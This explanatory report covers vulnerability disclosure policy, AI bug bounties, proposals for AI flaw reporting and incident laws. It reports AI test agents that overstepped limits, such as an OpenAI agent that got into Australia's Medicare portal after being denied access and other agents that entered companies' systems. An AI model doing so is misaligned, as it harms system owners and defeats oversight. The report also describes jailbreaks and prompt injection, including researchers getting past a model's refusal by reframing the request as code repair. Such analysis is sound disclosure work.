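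Developers disagreed about whether to keep embargoes for flaws found with AI. Jeremy Stanley of the Open Infrastructure Foundation was tempted to assume that others could easily find anything a language model had found, and to give up on embargoes for such flaws. Greg Dahlman answered that AI had made flaws much easier to find and report without making repairs equally fast, and that shorter embargoes would not change that. The Linux kernel project took the approach that tempted Stanley and began immediately publishing reports that appear to be AI-generated. Qualys, which finds many Linux flaws, said it would coordinate kernel flaws only with the kernel team. On the oss-security list, Alexander did not blame Qualys, but thought a carefully timed warning to distributors could still help in some cases.

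### The PHP leak

The largest test came in October 2026, with two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. The flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, let a stranger run code on a web server. @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない* (2026), which follows the PHP Foundation's account, reports that a developer had noticed signs of one of them in 2024. Nobody had shown how to attack it, the possible fixes risked breaking existing programs, and the developers could not agree on a fix. The Foundation later called this a structural failure.

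On 11 August 2026 the security company Calif, using AI tools, reported a working attack with the same cause. OpenAI independently pointed to that cause the same day. OpenAI and the security firm Wiz later reported further ways to exploit it. The team settled on a release date of 22 October.

The embargo failed. On 17 October someone tried the attack on a decoy server run by Amazon, which could not tell how the attacker had learned of it. On 20 October a forum user posted the CVE numbers, apparently without knowing about the embargo (Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*). PHP brought its release forward by a day. Calif then accidentally published a video of its attack, and Chainguard, which had received the fixes early, shipped them to customers before they were available to everyone else. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports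 of attacks justified this. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argued that the reports did not hold up.

Richter (2026) reported in *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* that Cloudflare counted thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement and hundreds of thousands within two hours after it. British and EU authorities advised organisations to isolate systems they could not patch, and many took their websites offline.

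The damage so far has been much smaller than those numbers suggest. About three weeks later, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mostly through firewalls that run PHP internally. Attackers have to adapt the exploit to each target, which offers some protection. That may not last, because Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* found that the strongest AI models could adapt it in hours, although the freely downloadable models it tested could not.

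Many PHP servers will stay vulnerable for a long time. When the fix came out, 73% of installations were running unsupported versions, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. Since July, PHP's security team has published 15 CVEs and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. The Foundation now wants the companies that depend on PHP to pay for its security, Constantin reported in *A structural failure* (2026).

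### Thirty days

In November 2026 the two best-known teams that set disclosure deadlines shortened them. On 13 November Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days it had allowed since 2021 for installing patches. It now publishes a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and 30 days on 3 January 2028. Project Zero also abolished its 14-day grace period, though it may still make rare exceptions for hardware.

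Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* gives the team's reasons. Attackers are more likely to find a flaw during an embargo, and they can turn a patch into an exploit almost at once, so withholding details for a month after a fix gives users a false sense of secrecy. The team was also finding several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and it no longer had time to argue with each vendor about whether a flaw was fixed.

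Three days later Anthropic announced that reports made from 1 January 2027 would have deadlines of 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows 14 more days to a vendor that is making progress, and generally holds back full technical details for 30 days after a patch. The table shows when those details would come out for three serious flaws. The last column uses the 71 days PHP took from Calif's report to the release.

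| Rule | Fix on day 20 | Fix on day 40 | Fix on day 71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2021 to 2026 | day 50 | day 70 | day 101 |
| Project Zero, from November 2026 | day 90 | day 90 | day 90 |
| Project Zero, from February 2027 | day 60 | day 60 | day 60 |
| Project Zero, from January 2028 | day 30 | day 30 | day 30 |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | day 50 | day 30, or day 70 with an extension | day 30, or day 44 with an extension |

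Under a 30-day rule, details of the PHP attack would have been public from 10 September, 41 days before anyone could install a fix. Supporters of short deadlines could reply that PHP's developers would have worked faster, and that somebody had the exploit by day 67 anyway. But the delay came partly from a hard engineering choice that the developers had failed to make in two years, and a tighter deadline could have produced a bad fix for software that most websites rely on.

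The teams disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect its deadline. Project Zero argues that attackers are no more likely to find a dangerous flaw than a minor one, so it gives both the same time. Anthropic's rule makes sense if the aim is to help maintainers decide what to fix first. Project Zero's rule saves the finder from arguing about severity ratings with vendors, who have an interest in keeping them low.

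Vendors told Project Zero that a harsh deadline could make them fix its reports ahead of more severe ones, and that some might stop trying. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that maintainers were eventually "just going to burn out and give up". Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero answered that volunteer projects had fixed every flaw her team reported in 2026 within 30 days, except one that took 31. That is good evidence that volunteers can meet the deadline for a few well-documented reports, but much weaker evidence that they can do so when dozens arrive at once. Under its policy, Anthropic tries to address this by agreeing on a pace with maintainers before sending large numbers of reports.

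Not all maintainers want more time. Michael Catanzaro, who tracked security reports for GNOME, a desktop system for Linux, cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for reports from August 2026. In Help Net Security's *AI-generated reports push GNOME to shorten its disclosure window* (2026), he explained that GNOME's developers either fix a flaw within a few weeks or leave it until the deadline, so keeping flaws secret for longer gained little. He thought the kernel's immediate publication was too harsh because it could push people to rush repairs. He also found the work tiring, calling it "largely a secretarial duty", and planned to stop by December, with nobody lined up to replace him.

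Nick Wellnhofer, the only maintainer of libxml2, had gone further in 2025. Apple, Google and Microsoft all use the library in their products. He refused all embargoes and said he would publish each report immediately and treat it like any other bug. OSNews' *libxml2 maintainer ends embargoed vulnerability reports, citing unsustainable burden* reports his view that coordinated disclosure mostly benefits large companies while volunteers do the unpaid work. Money or patches from those companies might have met that objection, but a longer deadline would still have left volunteers doing the work unpaid.

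### Weak cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses that no single vendor can patch, whereas everyone in these disputes assumes that somebody can write a patch. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they said that while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government before the announcement. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

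A mathematical weakness in an algorithm affects every product that uses it, even if the programmers made no mistakes. Websites, browsers, banks and device makers have to replace the algorithm, and both ends of a connection must support the new one before either can drop the old. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky met with the main makers of DNS software in one room, and they agreed on a plan for a patch. Anthropic and OpenAI know exactly what is wrong in this case, but they don't expect to finish their own switch until the first half of 2027. Anthropic's 30-day deadline would expire long before then, but its November policy change allowed longer timelines when a flaw requires changes to technical standards.

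The companies' silence is open to the objection Halvar Flake made to Kaminsky, that outsiders cannot judge how long the secret will last. Two companies have already found such weaknesses independently, and others may be close. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cyber-security agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. Everyone else has to take this on trust, as administrators did in 2008. However, the weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers, so an organisation can start moving to those standards without knowing which of its current algorithms is weak. By contrast, a website owner who heard in October only that PHP had a serious flaw could do little except switch the site off.

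## Outside reporting of flaws in AI systems, 2021 to 2026

People who report problems with AI systems often have to argue first that the problems are flaws. A chatbot that invents a court ruling, or gives dangerous instructions in response to a cleverly phrased question, may be running exactly the code its developers wrote. By contrast, everyone agrees that a weak encryption algorithm is a flaw, even if replacing it takes years. An AI flaw is any behaviour or weakness of an AI system that causes or enables harm, whether or not it is a security vulnerability. AI companies adopted bounties and disclosure policies from the software industry, but at first they mostly paid for flaws that resembled software flaws.

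### Who pays for what

In July 2021, after users complained that its photo-cropping tool favoured white faces, Twitter published the tool's code, gave entrants a week to find harms in it and offered prizes of up to $3,500 at the DEF CON hacker conference. Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student at the Swiss university EPFL, won by generating artificial faces, altering them step by step and showing that the tool tended to prefer the thinner, younger and lighter-skinned versions. An ordinary bug bounty would have rejected his report because it described no security flaw. Twitter took little risk, because it had already stopped cropping most photos automatically on phones.

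In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised either to offer bounties, contests or prizes for weaknesses such as unsafe behaviour, or to add their AI systems to the bounties they already ran. The second option let a company keep the promise without paying for reports of unsafe behaviour.

OpenAI had started a bug bounty three months earlier, with rewards of $200 to $20,000, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023). The bounty covered OpenAI's websites and services but not what its models wrote. OpenAI said that model safety problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and asked people to report them through a separate form.

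Google extended its bug bounty to AI products in October 2023 and presented the change as part of carrying out the White House commitments (Google, 2023). The program's scope table excluded harmful uses that other tools already made possible, such as getting a chatbot to give an answer that anyone could find online (Google, 2023). Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* had already distinguished vulnerabilities, which need a fix, from abuse risks, which come from features that people can misuse. Removing such a feature is often the wrong answer, so Google wants protections that limit the misuse at scale.

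Anthropic's 2024 bounty covered some of what the others left out, offering up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks in areas such as chemical and biological weapons (Anthropic). A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, and a universal one works on almost any forbidden question. Only invited researchers could take part, and they tested a safety system that Anthropic had not yet released. In May 2025 Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks found on social media, if they got a model to reveal information about biological threats. Such a report is like telling a software vendor that attackers are already using a flaw. One stated aim of the current programme is to check whether Anthropic's own monitoring detects the attacks (Anthropic).

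The table gives the main public terms at the three companies. They come from OpenAI's safety bounty, launched in March (OpenAI, 2026), Anthropic's public bounty terms of 7 May 2026, and SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, which describes rules from October 2025.

| Company | Pays for | Does not pay for | Other routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | hijacked agents, harmful actions by agents, leaks of company secrets, ways round account bans | jailbreaks, and content-policy bypasses with no demonstrated harm | private bounties from time to time, for example on biological risks |
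| Anthropic | flaws in its infrastructure and code | jailbreaks, harmful content, false statements | an email address, and separate programmes for some jailbreaks |
| Google | attacks that change a victim's account, leak data or steal a model | jailbreaks and other problems with content | reporting buttons inside each product |

OpenAI's new bounty is the broadest, since it pays for some harms that are not security vulnerabilities. Google's AI bounty pays up to $30,000 for one report, including bonuses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. In the roughly two years to October 2025, Google paid more than $430,000 for flaws in AI products. All of its bounties together paid over $12 million in 2022.

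Rules on publication vary too. Google announced in *Expanding Transparency* that it will automatically publish reports that are submitted from 1 December 2026 and earn $10,000 or more, at least 30 days after the fix. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish, but in its terms it asks them to reveal nothing until it has confirmed in writing that they may. The terms set no deadline of their own and refer to HackerOne's general guidelines. Yet Anthropic will soon hold other vendors to a 30-day limit for serious flaws.

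### What 264 vendors accept

The largest study of these policies is by Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. They searched security.txt files, bounty platforms and the web for the disclosure policies of 264 companies on the AI product lists of Gartner, a market-research firm. They found no policy for 96 companies, or 36%. Only 48 of the other 168 companies had policies that mentioned AI flaws. The earliest mention was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bug bounty.

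They then counted how often policies listed each kind of flaw as eligible or ineligible. These are some of the results.

| Kind of flaw | Eligible | Ineligible |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model (extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| False statements (hallucination) | 1 | 6 |

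In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, and the system follows them. Companies usually accepted reports of flaws they could describe as a breach of security, whatever the technique. They were least willing to accept reports of flaws in the content a model generates.

Eight vendors said they excluded flaws that had no demonstrable impact, and seven said the behaviour was what they expected of a model. Five objected that such flaws could not be reproduced reliably, four accepted the risk as low, and two said they could not patch them. Google added that a jailbreak affects only the session of the person who performs it. Piao and colleagues saw some sense in these reasons, and pointed out that nobody expects a spell-checker to refuse to correct an abusive letter. The comparison is limited, because a model can write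 such a letter itself.

Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of 320 reported incidents involving companies in the sample, yet only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The 41% is probably too high, because journalists supplied many of the incidents and a chatbot's offensive remark makes an easier story than a data leak that the company quietly fixed. Still, the gap between the two figures is too large for this bias to explain all of it.

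The figures describe policies, which can differ from practice. Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, didn't mention AI flaws in its policy but had patched a prompt injection vulnerability. The study also ends in August 2025, when OpenAI still directed all reports of AI flaws to a form.

### Proposals for a wider channel

The first proposal dealt with the risk to testers. In March 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, asked AI companies for two promises. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The legal promise was to extend the safe harbour familiar from software to good-faith testing of models.

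The technical promise was new because testing a hosted model requires an account, which the company can close. Midjourney had banned the film artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator could reproduce scenes from films. Longpre and Kapoor wanted companies to stop suspending good-faith researchers, and suggested that universities or other independent bodies could vouch for researchers in advance or hear appeals. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused an exemption for research into bias and similar flaws in generative AI, partly because the obstacles came from companies' terms and account controls, not from copyright law's ban on breaking digital locks.

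Piao and colleagues found a legal safe harbour for researchers in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws and in 18% of the others. It is less certain how far this protection extends to tests of the model itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* invites people to email jailbreaks, but it excludes red teaming of models, and its promise not to sue covers only research that follows the policy. Anthropic also reserves the sole right to decide who acted in good faith.

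*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed judging reports against the developer's own documentation. A developer would publish an extended model card setting out what the model is for and how it should behave, and a departure from the card would count as a flaw. If people kept finding problems the card did not cover, the developer would have to widen it. An automated process would check each claim, and an independent panel would settle disputes. This definition of a flaw resembles the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability, which also depends on a policy, though that policy may be implicit.

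*To Err is AI*, by McGregor and colleagues, describes an event at DEF CON in August 2024 where 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A panel from the model's safety programme judged the reports and paid for those that showed a need to change the model's documentation. Finders did not have to show that the model could be repaired. However, the panel's members came from the vendor, so the exercise did not test independent judgement of the reports.

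In March 2025 Longpre, Klyman and colleagues combined these ideas in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They proposed a standard report form with rules of conduct for finders. They also wanted every large developer to run a disclosure programme that accepted all kinds of AI flaw and protected the people reporting them. Finally, they called for a centre to pass reports to everyone affected, essentially a CERT/CC for AI.

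Longpre, Zhu and colleagues went on to build the form in *FLARE-AI* (2026). They compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. Many AI researchers did not know about the existing channels. The forms ranged from seven fields for OpenAI's bounty to 53 for MITRE's AI database, and only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. Most asked for the model's name but not its version, or whether the user had reached it through a website, an app or another company's product. Developers need these details to find the problem.

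Reporters using FLARE-AI first answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the system stops the report and directs the person to the proper authorities, because possessing the material, even as evidence, can be a crime. The other two answers determine which questions follow. Only six of up to 30 questions are compulsory. The system then produces a file that both people and computers can read, which the reporter can download or send to any of several dozen developers, coordinators and databases at once.

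Longpre and colleagues tested prototypes of their form with researchers who used it to report flaws they had already found, and changed the wording where people had trouble. They have not yet measured whether the form brings in more reports or speeds up repairs.

### Five differences from software

These proposals assume that the software model can stretch, and that depends on what kind of flaw somebody reports.

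Engineers can usually trace a software vulnerability to a specific place, such as a few lines of a router's login code, then change those lines and test that everything else still works. A jailbreak can't be traced this way because the behaviour comes from everything the model learned, and retraining the model can change its answers to unrelated questions. Developers can add a classifier, a separate AI system that blocks dangerous requests, but a stricter classifier also blocks more legitimate ones. Software fixes can also be incomplete. The 2008 repair for the DNS flaw only made a forged answer much harder to guess, yet nobody said that Kaminsky, who found the flaw, should have kept it secret.

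Other people must also be able to reproduce a reported flaw. OpenAI pays for the hijacking of an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, only if the attack succeeds at least half the time. A tester who tries such an attack five times has a 97% chance of seeing it work at least once. If the attack succeeded one time in a hundred, the tester would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance. Yet an attacker who planted that rarer attack on a page that 10,000 agents read would hijack about 100 of them. The rule keeps triage manageable, but it excludes flaws that can hurt many people.

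Small changes in wording also matter. Willison (2026) described experiments by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell on forged text that imitates a model's own reasoning. When they rewrote the text in a different style without changing its meaning, the attack's average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Someone triaging a report could easily make such a change without noticing.

A single AI flaw often affects several developers. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of characters that got past the safeguards of openly available models. The same strings worked on commercial models from several companies, though at very different rates. A flaw in a shared software library also affects several companies, and coordinators have handled such cases for decades. For AI flaws, the finder does this work. Anthropic's policy asks finders to send a separate report to each affected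 company. Longpre and colleagues saw little evidence that developers pass reports on to their competitors.

Someone then has to judge how serious the flaw is. The software industry rates vulnerabilities with a standard formula called CVSS. Anthropic acknowledged in 2026 that jailbreaks had no agreed scale, and published a draft scale for those that help with cyberattacks. The draft adds up four scores, for how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. Anthropic can raise the resulting level but not lower it.

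The first score depends on what other tools can do at the time. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell would have been severe in December 2021, before anything else could find it, and would score zero today, when every scanner finds it. A flaw's score can therefore fall to zero because a competitor releases a better model. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure what an attacker gains, but the developer doing the scoring benefits from a low result. Cattell's independent panel would help with this conflict of interest. Recognising duplicates is also hard, and Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gave this as one reason for planning grants for research on jailbreaks.

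The last difference is in the effects of publishing a flaw. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can block a published jailbreak for every user at once, so there is almost no patch gap. But publishing the jailbreak may also show people how to make variants, and nobody can recall a model whose files anyone could download. Finders of software flaws can wait for the patch before publishing, but it isn't clear what they would wait for when a jailbreak has no complete repair. Publishing examples of bias or false statements tells attackers little and tells users what to watch for.

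### One jailbreak, step by step

In June 2026, the US government treated a disputed AI behaviour as a dangerous vulnerability. Researchers had given Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model code with known or deliberately planted flaws and asked it to look for security problems. It refused. They then asked it to repair the code, which it did, and in several manual steps they turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs. After learning of this, the government ordered Anthropic on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate them from other users, so it shut both models down for everyone that evening.

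A software vendor normally hears of a flaw before anyone acts on it. In the router example, the finder first had to work out whom to tell. In this case, Anthropic's public bounty excluded jailbreaks and offered an email address, but the finding reached the company through a government order that, by Anthropic's account, gave no specific details.

During triage, Anthropic watched a demonstration and confirmed that the technique worked, but it disagreed with the government about how serious the problem was. Anthropic said the flaws the model had found were minor and already known, and that other companies' models could find them without the technique. Katie Moussouris, who had persuaded Microsoft to pay for reports of flaws, read the government's report at Anthropic's request and without payment. She thought the model was doing what defenders need it to do. On the draft scale Anthropic later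 published, a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new scores zero. The government evidently thought the matter serious enough to withdraw a product, and it may have had reasons it did not share.

The step after triage is repair, but Moussouris argued that Anthropic could not remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. A stricter classifier was possible, but it would have refused more ordinary programming work. If the behaviour was a flaw, other developers whose models behaved the same way also needed to know about it, but the order named only Anthropic's models.

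The last step in coordinated disclosure is the advisory, but users of Fable 5 had nothing to install. They learned what had happened from Anthropic's statement and press interviews while the model was offline. Anthropic later restored the model. It published its draft severity scale and opened a HackerOne channel for reports of cyber jailbreaks only after the dispute in which both were needed.

### What carries over

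One reply is that Fable 5 was an unusually bad fit for the ordinary process, which can handle many AI flaws. In July 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that a simple repetitive request made ChatGPT print passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. The flaw had a clear victim, anyone could check the demonstration, and OpenAI could block the request. The researchers pointed out that blocking it would not remove the memorised text from the model, but software vendors have the same problem when they block one attack without fixing the underlying mistake.

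Piao and colleagues describe this as judging a flaw by its outcome. If an attack leaks customers' data, the vendor should care about the leak, not whether the attacker used a database command or an English sentence. On this view, companies don't need special policies for most AI flaws, and the 115 vendors whose policies never mention them may already accept reports of them. But finders can't tell which of these vendors do, so they have to guess whether a report will earn them money, be ignored or get their account closed.

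Another reply is that most of the disclosure process doesn't depend on a patch. A vendor can publish a contact address, answer within a few days, promise not to sue and tell other affected companies even if it doesn't know how to repair the model. Changing the documentation, as the OLMo team did, at least warns users.

The harder objection is that handling reports takes a lot of work. Google now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and the average report is three times as long, because people use AI agents to find flaws and write them up. A channel that accepts any flaw, with six compulsory questions and a button that sends the answers to dozens of organisations, could put the same burden on all of them. FLARE-AI's early questions should help sort the reports, but they can't show whether a report is true. Companies with large safety teams could probably cope, but a small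 company that builds a product on someone else's model might not, and it often couldn't fix the model anyway. Piao and colleagues suggest that such companies should forward reports to the model's developer or say clearly whose model they use.

### What developers see in their own logs

A router maker needs outsiders to report flaws because it doesn't know what happens inside the routers it has sold. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can record what the model does, so by checking those records it can find some flaws that no outsider would ever see.

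On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine in an internal test. Australia's Medicare statistics portal denied it access to some files. The agent tried other techniques, got in, read public and non-public files and wrote files to a server, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). The government found no sign that the agent had reached anyone's personal information. Neither the agency that ran the portal nor OpenAI noticed at the time. OpenAI found the activity on 11 August while searching past tests for actions its models should not have taken.

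ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it then needed time for "validating and investigating the facts". On 1 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister without mentioning the breach, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026). It is unclear whether Altman knew of it. On 10 September OpenAI emailed the agency's mailbox for researchers' vulnerability reports. The agency told the government's cyber-security centre five days later.

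OpenAI had used the wrong channel, the one that the software norm provides. It was a finder in one sense, since its agent had shown that the portal was insecure, but it was also responsible for the intrusion. A human researcher who had read non-public files, written to the server and waited weeks to report it would have broken almost any disclosure policy. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to both the delay and the use of a public mailbox.

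Other companies had similar cases. In July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September Google acknowledged that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems without permission during a safety test in May, and Meta disclosed a break-in by a model under evaluation. Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, including the Medicare breach.

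In these cases the agents were running in the developers' own tests, so no customer could have reported what happened. Bounties would not have helped much either. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that testers concentrate on what a model says and neglect the system around it. The Medicare breach supports their argument, because it depended on which websites a test agent could reach and whether anyone was watching.

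Logs don't reveal every flaw. A conversation in which a chatbot confidently gives someone a false legal citation looks like a successful one. The bias Kulynych found appears only when somebody compares many pictures, and people could recognize ChatGPT's leak of contact details only by checking whether the details were real. Developers also have no logs for models that people download and run themselves, so outside reports are nearly the only source of information about flaws in those models.

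Outsiders also can't check a company's account of its own logs. Nineteen published cases could mean that OpenAI's agents misbehave more than others, or that OpenAI looked harder and was more open about what it found. A company that searches its records and publishes the results risks lawsuits and police inquiries, and Australia set up a task force that will consider whether OpenAI committed a crime. Safe-harbour promises protect finders from vendors, but nothing comparable protects a developer that reports its own agent, and it would be hard to design a protection that did not also excuse the break-in.

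### Incident laws

Several governments now require developers to report some of what they find. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The term covers deaths or injuries from stolen model files or from a model that escapes control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. Members of the public can also report such incidents to the office.

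New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

The EU's AI Act requires two groups to report serious incidents. Providers of high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, normally have 15 days to report one, but a July 2026 amendment postponed the Act's requirements for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents "without undue delay" since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, sets fixed deadlines for these reports, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

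The table applies the periods to the Medicare breach, counting from the day OpenAI found it. It actually gave notice on 10 September.

| Rule | Period | Last day, counting from 11 August | Did it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | 26 August | almost certainly not: nobody was hurt, and catastrophe was not in prospect |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | 14 August at the earliest | no, not yet in force |
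| EU code of practice | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 16 August | doubtful: limited harm, outside the EU |

Even if California's rule had applied, OpenAI would have owed the report to California, not Australia. The three laws require a developer to inform a regulator but don't specify how it should inform the organisation its agent broke into.

A shorter reporting deadline would have removed less than half of the delay. The breach went unnoticed for 54 days, OpenAI took 30 more to report it, and the email then took five to reach the cyber-security centre. A strict reporting rule could have saved most of the last 35 days, but only better monitoring could have shortened the first 54. If the deadline runs from discovery, it can also give a company a reason not to look for breaches, unless the law requires it to look.

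Legislators regulating software security had an easier job than those regulating AI, because they could copy established practices such as the public contact address. California defined an AI incident in September 2025, about a year before OpenAI published most of its cases. The legislature had to imagine what incidents would look like, and it thought of deaths, stolen models and deception. The first well-documented cases were mostly intrusions by test agents that did modest damage, and they fall below the law's threshold.

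These AI laws began by requiring developers to report incidents to governments, whereas software laws first required vendors to accept reports from people who found flaws and added reports to governments later. None of the AI laws requires a developer to run a channel for outside reports of model behaviour, answer the people who send them or leave those people's accounts open. Software users can read advisories about flaws, but California exempts AI incident reports from its public-records law and will publish only anonymised summaries, so other developers may not learn enough to recognise the same problem in their own systems.

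Acting early still has advantages. The Medicare breach shows that a company may take a month to tell a government about an intrusion when no rule requires it to act faster, and thirty years of argument would be a long time to wait for companies to report sooner. California also requires its technology department to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, so the state can correct poor ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reported that Albanese wants lessons from the breach to inform the AI standards law that Australia's government is preparing.
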